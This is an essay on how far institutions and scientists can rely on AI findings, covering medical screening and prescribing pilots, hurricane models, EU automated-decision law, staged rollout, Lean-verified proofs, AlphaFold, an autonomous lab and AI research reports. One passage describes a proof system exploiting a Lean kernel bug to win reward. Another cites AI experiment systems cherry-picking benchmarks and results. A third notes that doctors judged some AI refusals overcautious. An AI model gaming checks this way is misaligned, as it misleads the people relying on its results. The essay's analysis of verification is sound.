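In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device of its kind to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A nurse or assistant photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

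Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They locked the software before the trial began. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received a few hours' training, as they would in ordinary use. Specialists at an independent reading centre, who did not see the software's result, determined the right answer from better images that trained photographers took with other equipment.

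The trial produced complete results for 819 people, 198 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 87.2% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. Because only 198 people had the disease, the sensitivity is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval reaches down to about 82%.

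If 1,000 similar people took the test, about 240 would have the disease. The software would detect 209 of them and miss 31. It would also refer about 71 healthy people. So about a quarter of its referrals and about 4% of its all-clears would be wrong.

These error rates are tolerable in a screening test, though the benefits agency could not accept them. A specialist examines every patient the system refers, so its positive results are never treated as settled. A wrong all-clear stands for a year, but the disease usually progresses slowly in that time, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. The device is also limited to adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

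The benefits agency could copy this asymmetry. Its system could close a file by itself when it finds nothing wrong, because a mistake there costs the agency some money but doesn't harm the claimant. A finding against the claimant would still go to a caseworker.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah law lets an AI policy office suspend some rules for approved companies, and in January 2026 a company called Doctronic began a pilot there in which an AI system renews prescriptions. Patients answer its questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system then either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

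The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review by doctors. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

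The system had still not acted alone by August, seven months after the launch. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot remained in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every case. The company had described the threshold differently from the contract, telling Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The difference matters because the contract's 250 patients, spread over the list of about 190 drugs, would average little more than one per drug.

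In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

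The 97% figure is generous because a second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the system's score but never lower it. If the second doctor had agreed with the system 91% of the time regardless of the first doctor's doubts, the figure would have been about 99%. The 97% implies that the second doctor agreed with the system in about two-thirds of the disputed cases.

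Agreement between the doctors and the AI system is also weak evidence that the system was right, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. If the patient doesn't mention the ulcer, the system and the doctor may approve the same dangerous renewal. An audit would have to examine some patients or follow them for several months to find such errors.

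The company's claim of 99.2% agreement with clinicians comes from comparing the system's treatment plans with doctors' plans in 500 urgent-care consultations. The pilot needs the system to be validated for renewals, and urgent care is outside that domain.

The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between the system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, states that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other, which is a sensible standard where competent doctors differ. But the published results came from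 Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed at least one drug from the list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in a letter that it learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and asked for the AI prescribing pilot to stop. The state refused. The health policy scholar Michelle Mello raises the longer-term concern that once an institution has accepted a system, its supplier may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it received at first (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*).

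A second Utah pilot has clearer conditions. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors review a 10% sample each month. To advance, the system needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

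Doctronic's contract names agreement as a benchmark, but its review plan does not state what score the system must reach. Under Nolla's rule, Doctronic would fail on the 91% figure and pass on the 97% figure, so a pass mark is of little use without a definition of agreement. "No serious adverse events" is also weaker than it sounds, because by the rule of three, seeing none in 100 patients is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. That rate may be acceptable for mild acne creams but would not be for blood thinners.

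### Hurricanes and the human forecast

Weather forecasters can build a track record with far less effort than doctors or benefits agencies can. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast for each storm that predicts its position up to five days ahead. Meteorologists follow the storm anyway, so five days later they know how many miles the forecast was off. A storm that lasts ten days produces about 40 forecasts, and meteorologists can score roughly half of them at the full five days.

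A hurricane's path does not depend on whether anyone believed the forecast, whereas a claimant may give up after a wrong finding and leave the error hidden. Forecasters can also compare every model on the same storms. The main limitation is that forecasts made six hours apart tend to share errors, so 40 forecasts for one storm are much weaker evidence than 40 forecasts for different storms.

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts through 6 September, by up to 30% at five days ahead. It roughly matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

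Human forecasters still issue the official forecast, for good reasons. A forecast covers much more than the storm's path, including the area of damaging wind, and forecasters use it to decide where to issue warnings. They can compare the model with others and with aircraft measurements, and they avoid abrupt changes to the predicted track that might lead officials to order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. The model's good average accuracy over part of a season is also little evidence of how it will handle a rare kind of storm. And a few forecasters cost very little compared with the damage from a hurricane that hits an unprepared city, so their work is worth paying for even if they seldom catch a serious mistake.

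These reasons support keeping a person responsible for the forecast, but they don't justify adjusting the model's track by intuition. If the model's advantage persists, forecasters should start from its track and, like the benefits agency's caseworkers, overrule it only when they can name a fact it did not have, such as an aircraft reading.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

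An institution might try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

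The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, applicants would have little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

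The benefits agency's caseworkers are in a similar position to the bank's staff. If they approve nearly every finding without opening the bank record, the system has in practice made the decision. A high approval rate alone does not prove this, because if the system is right 99% of the time, an excellent caseworker will also approve about 99% of its findings. The agency has to show how many of the wrong findings its caseworkers reject, and that they have the evidence, time and authority to reject them.

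In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This comes close to the right to reasons in American law, and it would require the agency to tell the claimant that the finding was based on the sister's transfers.

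Some governments want looser rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if people can learn of them, respond, contest them and obtain human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions using sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision. Germany's general law on administrative procedure sets a useful limit for public agencies by allowing a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgement.

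### Releasing a system in stages

The failures and successes suggest an order in which the benefits agency could give its system more independence:

| Stage | What happens to a finding | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel | Caseworkers decide without seeing it | How often the system is right, compared with investigated cases |
| Review all | A caseworker approves or rejects it before anyone acts | Whether it works in real files, and how many errors caseworkers catch |
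| Review a sample | It takes effect after a notice period, and staff examine a random share before then | Whether the error rate holds in ordinary use |
| Act alone | It takes effect after the notice period if it is within the stated domain | Whether later audits and appeals reveal a change |

Running a system in parallel harms nobody, because the agency does not act on its findings. The eye-screening trial came close to this, since specialists established the answers separately. MiDAS began at the last stage. In Doctronic's pilot, doctors reviewed every recommendation at first, but the company's earlier published study had tested diagnosis and treatment rather than renewals.

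A good result in a parallel trial does not show what will happen once people use the findings. Software may drop the confidence figure, as it did for the claimant with the sister, or a caseworker may hurriedly approve everything. The agency can look for such faults by limiting the first release to 5,000 findings and having caseworkers review each one, which costs about $135,000 at $27 per check. If 1% of the findings are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of the errors, they will stop 30 and let 20 through, so investigators should also independently examine some of the approved findings.

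In the third stage, the timing of the review matters. Doctronic's doctors are to examine the second group of renewals after the pharmacy receives them, when a patient may already have taken the drug. The benefits agency can usually delay payment changes until after the review. Giving every claimant 30 days' notice would allow time for staff to examine the sample and for claimants to send in their leases.

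The agency has already worked out how many cases it needs to support a given error rate. It should also write down the pass mark for each stage before it sees the results, and count severe errors separately. Someone who does not gain from the savings should approve each move between stages, and the evidence should not come only from the supplier's reviewers. After a severe error, the agency returns that kind of case to full review until it understands the cause. A new version runs in parallel again, at least for the cases where its answers differ from the old version's.

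At the last stage, the agency lets the system act alone only within a specific domain. It might let one version act alone on differences of up to $500 a month between an employer's payroll record and a claimant's declaration, if the account has one holder and the claimant has not objected. Random audits would continue. The agency could also let the system close files in which it finds nothing. Findings about shared accounts would stay under full review, because the system is wrong about 10% of them.

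This agency should never move fraud decisions to the last stage, because it can seldom establish independently whether a claimant lied. The system can flag a $400 difference between a declaration and a payroll record, and a caseworker can then ask the claimant to explain it.

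## When scientists should build on AI findings

How far scientists should build on an AI finding depends largely on how easily and how well someone can check it. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, while a finding of fraud is very hard to verify. Most scientific findings fall between these two.

### What a proof checker does

A proof on paper leaves out many small steps, and referees judge whether a competent reader could fill them in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. It includes every step, and there are so many that checking them generally takes a computer. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians.

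The author writes the theorem's statement and then its proof as code in Lean's programming language. A proof of "if A, then B", for example, is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, applies fixed rules to confirm that the function does this. Because the kernel checks only the finished code, it doesn't matter whether the author found the proof by insight or by guessing, and a mathematician doesn't need a track record for the AI system that wrote the proof.

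People once had to write the code for formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days, according to Hales.

### What a passing proof leaves to people

People still have to check that the formal statement is the right one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that looks right but covers Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody could prove it, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

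A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally required a to be both positive and less than 1. No whole number meets both conditions, so the statement would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a short proof of it that didn't prove Fermat's theorem.

Definitions can hide the same kind of mistake. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Checking that the theorem is stated correctly would require a person to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most irregular groups, and regarded the proof as the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof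 is good evidence that the definitions are not too narrow, because a list with a group missing would be false and nobody could prove it. It is weaker evidence that they are not too broad, because broader definitions would make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the theorem formalized in Lean isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems with code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. One paper claims to resolve a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower corollary.

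A proof also depends on axioms, the assumptions it starts from. Lean has three standard axioms, but a file can add others, so a careful checker lists every axiom the final theorem depends on. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) describes the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, with infinitely many extremely large sets added, is consistent. Few mathematicians worry that this extended set theory is inconsistent.

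The kernel is a more practical concern, because a bug there could let a false proof through. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two reports on such bugs in August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents are very good at finding these weaknesses. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof might learn to exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem.

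Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, which check the same proof separately. They have a proof that one of these, con-leche, cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof, under close human supervision. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause a mistake, so there is also con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language. The two kernels use the same algorithm but different compilers, so a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. This is a better check than a second language model usually provides, because the developers know which errors the kernels could share and designed con-ron to avoid them.

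### A conjecture about quantum computers

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from the late 2000s, is about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. It holds that if such a polynomial has a low degree and its value varies a lot, at least one variable has a substantial influence on it.

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted this result because it limits what quantum computers can do. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after looking at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter. On most inputs, it reads at most a fixed power of T bits, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage on those inputs.

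*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof before having understood it: Lean had certified it, and human experts had gone over it. These checks guard against different mistakes. Lean would catch a gap in the reasoning that tired readers might miss, and experts would probably notice if the formal statement didn't match the conjecture. An earlier attempt at a proof, which Aaronson blogged about in 2019, turned out to be fallacious.

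The experts gave the proof a second check and also made it easier to understand. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) reorganised the argument into four main steps and connected each to earlier research. They left out refinements that gave the original a stronger bound, to make the ideas easier to see. They used Anthropic's public models, so their reading was not entirely independent of AI. However, they had worked on a special case of the conjecture and could judge what the models told them.

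A Lean certificate could not prevent people from misreading the result. Aaronson complains that one professor told 137,000 followers that the theorem had killed the dream of quantum supremacy, the idea that quantum computers can far outperform ordinary ones. The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring numbers, because that method relies on a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have. Someone who planned research around the professor's claim would be relying on a false premise that Lean had never checked.

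### How mathematicians checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to n stays very close to the number expected if each whole number x were prime with probability 1 ÷ ln(x). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of this hypothesis and a generalisation. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files.

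The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. The reasons it gave address questions that apply to any Lean proof. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in number theory had vetted, so Alpöge and Claude had not written the statement they were proving. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to Mathlib's statement.

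Finally, several kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy that contained only the logical steps, so any malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. All six kernels in Rubinstein's test also accepted that version, after five hours.

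People were much slower to understand the argument. Rubinstein used three companies' AI systems to draft a guide in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long, but it still did not fully prove thirteen hypotheses on which its central inequality depended. Alpöge wrote that the argument was "incredibly long at the moment" and intended to work on understanding and simplifying it.

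### What a proof about software covers

Engineers can use the same technique to prove that a program behaves correctly, as long as they can define correct behavior. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

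The properties are narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 small test programs, which programmers normally feed with random data to see whether a library crashes. Claude proved that each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover other processors, larger inputs, or programs that call the library in ways the tests don't.

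A proof that an image library never crashes doesn't establish that the library does its job. A library that returned a blank picture every time could pass the same proof. Even so, the proof gives much stronger assurance against crashes than testing could. A tester who tries a billion random inputs may still miss the one an attacker would choose, while the proof covers every input.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Tolmach and Klaus write for a firm that sells this kind of work, but the argument is sound. AI can help with these decisions too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems on one benchmark. If the same rate applied to 239 specifications,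 about three would be wrong, and the proof checker would not identify which.

The benefits agency's filter for joint accounts has a similar limit. Even if the filter were proven to work, it would not protect the claimant who collects her sister's rent, because her account is in one name.

### Whether a result nobody understands can count as settled

When OpenAI released its results in October, almost no human appeared to have understood any of the proofs, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant, though the proof did have a Lean certificate.

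One argument for accepting such results is that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not checked. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) points out that no researcher can verify every result. Researchers trust referees, and a correct Lean check of the right statement is better evidence of truth than a referee's approval. Mathematicians can also often use a theorem without understanding its proof. Aaronson and Ambainis showed years ago what their conjecture would imply about quantum computers, so those consequences follow if the conjecture is true. Number theorists have likewise written many papers that begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

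The record so far also gives some reason to trust AI results with Lean certificates, though less than it seems to. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody had needed to retract any such result, while several without a certificate had been wrong. By mid-November, three of OpenAI's roughly 400 papers without Lean code had failed because of a sign error, a rate of about 0.75%. If the roughly 250 theorems whose code did state the main result had failed at the same rate, there would still be about a 15% chance of seeing no failures. Nobody had systematically tested all 250. Once someone has confirmed that the code states the main result, the way the kernel works is a better reason to trust it than the record.

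The main argument against this is that mathematicians want a proof to do more than establish that a theorem is true. An explained proof can supply methods for other problems, show which assumptions matter, and reveal that a formal statement doesn't express the intended claim. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. For instance, a poor definition becomes harder to replace once thousands of other proofs use it.

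The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not yet treated the problem as settled. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the institute called the formally verified proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but wrote that its prize rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and that it saw value in an unhurried evaluation.

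The two sides are partly answering different questions. A number theorist who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a premise can use it now, because it only has to be true. A prize committee, a university choosing a professor, or a teacher preparing a course has to know who understands the argument and what is new in it. For those purposes, the proof is not yet settled, however many kernels have accepted it. The case for using an unexplained theorem is weaker when its statement depends on thousands of lines of unreviewed definitions, and it is then sensible to have people read the definitions first.

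### One conference's answer

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had to decide how to handle papers whose authors might not understand them. It had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the concern that people can now use AI to solve important problems without knowing the area or why the problems matter.

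STOC limits each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting and publishes the papers with the authors' names. Authors, committee members and reviewers may use AI, though the committee expects reviewers to make their own judgements. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must appear on screen and may not use the video to correct the paper or fill a gap in a proof. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk.

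These rules suit a conference because conferences exist partly to let researchers question one another. They would be a poor test of whether a theorem is true, since an author can be right or wrong regardless of how well they speak. AI can also help an author rehearse an explanation, although it can't easily prepare them for every question after a live talk.

Despite the limit of five, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching them all would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, so their main effect may be to discourage people from submitting papers they cannot explain.

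### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists can measure the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope, but this may take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, often within minutes.

AlphaFold's track record began with an unusually good test. The organisers of CASP, a competition held every two years, collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and ask entrants to predict them, so nobody can train a model on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted protein backbones with a median error of about 1 angstrom, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method had a median error of 2.8 angstroms. John Jumper and colleagues published these results in *Nature* in 2021.

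AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence, and one below 50 means users should not interpret the predicted position. When DeepMind and its partners predicted the structures of almost all human proteins in 2021, 36% of the amino acids scored above 90 and 58% scored above 70. Many of the rest are in regions with no fixed shape. AlphaFold can predict two parts of a protein accurately and still join them at the wrong angle, so it gives a separate estimate of how well it has placed the parts relative to one another.

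Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold's confidence scores against experimental data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023). They used 102 electron density maps, which show where a crystal's atoms are. No earlier model of the protein had influenced the maps. The median difference between a prediction and the published structure was about 1 angstrom. Two crystals of the same protein typically differed by 0.6 angstroms, so some of the disagreement was natural variation. But about 10% of even the most confident predictions had errors large enough to make them useless for detailed work such as drug design.

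A biologist can accept the risk that a prediction is wrong when a mistake would be quick to discover. Suppose a high-confidence prediction of a protein's structure shows which amino acid to alter in a week-long experiment. If the prediction has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, the expected loss is less than a day's work, and measuring the structure first would take far longer. A company about to spend years designing a drug to fit the same part of the protein should measure the structure first. Crystallographers often use a prediction as a first draft and correct it with their own X-ray data, so they check it as part of their work.

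AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including potential drugs. On a standard set of 428 cases, it placed the drug-like molecule within 2 angstroms of its measured position about 76% of the time. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues assembled about 2,600 newer structures and found that AlphaFold 3 and similar models became much less accurate as the cases differed more from the training data.

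Matthew Masters and colleagues tried a different test the same year. They altered the place where a molecule binds so that the molecule should no longer fit, but the models often still put it there. This suggests that the models had partly memorised where such molecules usually go. Developers have released better models since, but a drug company that wants to rely on one should repeat both tests, because new drugs tend to resemble past examples least. AlphaFold 2's track record on single proteins is weak evidence of how well a model will handle new drugs.

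### A laboratory that judged its own results

In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a laboratory in which robots mixed powders, heated them and analysed the products. Over 17 days it tried to make 58 compounds that earlier calculations had predicted to be stable. The researchers reported that it had made 41 of them and that these were new.

To identify a product, the A-Lab directed X-rays at the powder. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the arrangement of its atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with the pattern predicted for the target compound and estimated how much of the target the powder contained.

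Josh Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, examined the patterns themselves. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's fits were poor, and they judged this kind of automated analysis unreliable.

They found a deeper problem in the predictions. The calculations assumed that two similar metals in a compound would each have their own places in the crystal, but in real materials they often share the same places at random. The random version may be a substance that chemists have known for decades. Its X-ray pattern can look almost the same as that of the predicted compound, apart from a few weak peaks that appear only if the metals are ordered. Software set to look for the ordered compound can easily accept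 the random one as a match.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The re-analysis undermines the conclusion a chemist would want to build on, that the substances were new. It does not discredit the whole system, because the robots did make dozens of substances without help.

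The A-Lab's check failed for the same reason that rereading the bank statement fails at the benefits agency. The software looked for the predicted compound and did not seriously consider the more ordinary explanation. An expert could probably have examined all 41 patterns in a few weeks, which is a short time for a claim of this size. If a laboratory produced thousands of materials, experts could still examine a random sample and any others that researchers wanted to use.

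### Research reports

When an AI system writes a whole research report, readers need to check different kinds of statements in different ways. They can rerun the code behind a statistical result, or look up the paper behind a claim about earlier research. Testing an interpretation, such as the claim that a protein causes a disease by damaging a particular kind of cell, may take a new experiment.

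Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads the literature for up to 12 hours before it writes its report. Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues evaluated it in *Kosmos* (2025) by asking scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The scientists found 79.4% of them accurate, but the average hides a large difference:

| Type of statement | Accurate | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
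|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 25% |
| Earlier research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 34% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 63% |

A laboratory can use these figures to set a different rule for each type of statement. Suppose acting on a wrong statement wastes $500 of staff time, and a check costs $120 and catches 80% of errors. Ignoring the few correct statements that a checker would reject, the check pays for itself if more than 30% of statements are wrong. The error rate for data analysis is below 30% even at its upper bound, so the laboratory can use those statements without checking each one. It should check interpretations, because their observed error rate is 42%. The observed rate for statements about earlier research is only 18%, but a sample of 28 is too small to rule out a rate above 30%, so the laboratory should check more of them before deciding.

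If the next step were a $50,000 experiment, the break-even error rate would fall to 0.3%, and the laboratory should check all three types. It could start by rerunning the analysis, but that would not reveal whether the system had chosen the wrong analysis, because the same code would give the same misleading answer.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah looked for four faults in AI systems that run their own machine-learning experiments: choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and picking the best result after seeing the test scores. These faults were much easier to detect from the system's logs and code than from the finished paper. A laboratory that wants to accept an AI system's data analysis should therefore insist on the complete logs, including the analyses the system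 tried and left out.

Kosmos is a 2025 system, and newer ones are far more capable, but the difference between types of statement remains. A newer model still made many errors in the VeriHarness tests, even where all its attempts agreed. The October mathematics papers came from a still stronger system. People could accept a theorem in them within a day of checking its formal statement, but they had to work through the surrounding explanation themselves. A biology laboratory has no equivalent of Lean for checking an interpretation. It can treat the interpretation as a hypothesis, ask the system which observation would prove it wrong, and make that observation before anyone designs a larger study around it.

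## How an accepted error spreads between institutions

Suppose the benefits agency records the sister's rent as income and passes the figure to a housing authority, which charges tenants 30% of their income. The claimant's own rent goes up by $120 a month. A lender then finds the same income in two official files and takes the match as confirmation, although both figures come from the agency's mistake.

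### Four routes

The housing authority copied a figure without a link to its source, so its staff can't see that it came from an AI finding. If the claimant wins her appeal, the agency will correct its own file, but nobody will tell the housing authority. If the agency acts on 1,000 wrong findings a year and three other bodies copy each one, those bodies will hold 3,000 wrong entries that the agency's corrections never reach.

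An error can also appear in several institutions without passing between them. If the housing authority and the lender both use the agency's AI system to read the same bank statement, each may conclude for itself that the rent is income, and their agreement then adds almost no evidence that it is.

Institutions with separate systems and separate evidence can still mislead one another. Suppose several bodies examine the claimant in turn. Each has its own evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and can see what earlier bodies decided but not why. If the first two accept the finding, the third should accept it even if its own evidence points the other way, because two opinions outweigh one. The same is true of every later body, so the tenth sees nine acceptances that reflect only two pieces of evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

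The first two bodies are both wrong in 4% of cases and both right in 64%. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the next two bodies start again, so about 6% of these sequences settle on the wrong answer. Eleven bodies that pooled their evidence and followed the majority would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

Finally, a system's errors can carry over into its next version. Suppose the agency trains a new version on most of last year's 100,000 findings, 1,000 of which are wrong, and tests it on the rest. A version that reproduces every old finding, including the mistakes, will score 100%, while one that gets every case right will score about 99%. The same problem arises when the agency checks new findings against old ones.

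### References to papers that don't exist

Scientific references are a good place to measure how far AI errors spread, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints (posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

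The researchers looked up each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. They used a language model to remove references that weren't to academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, then searched again. They then searched Google Scholar for the titles they still hadn't found.

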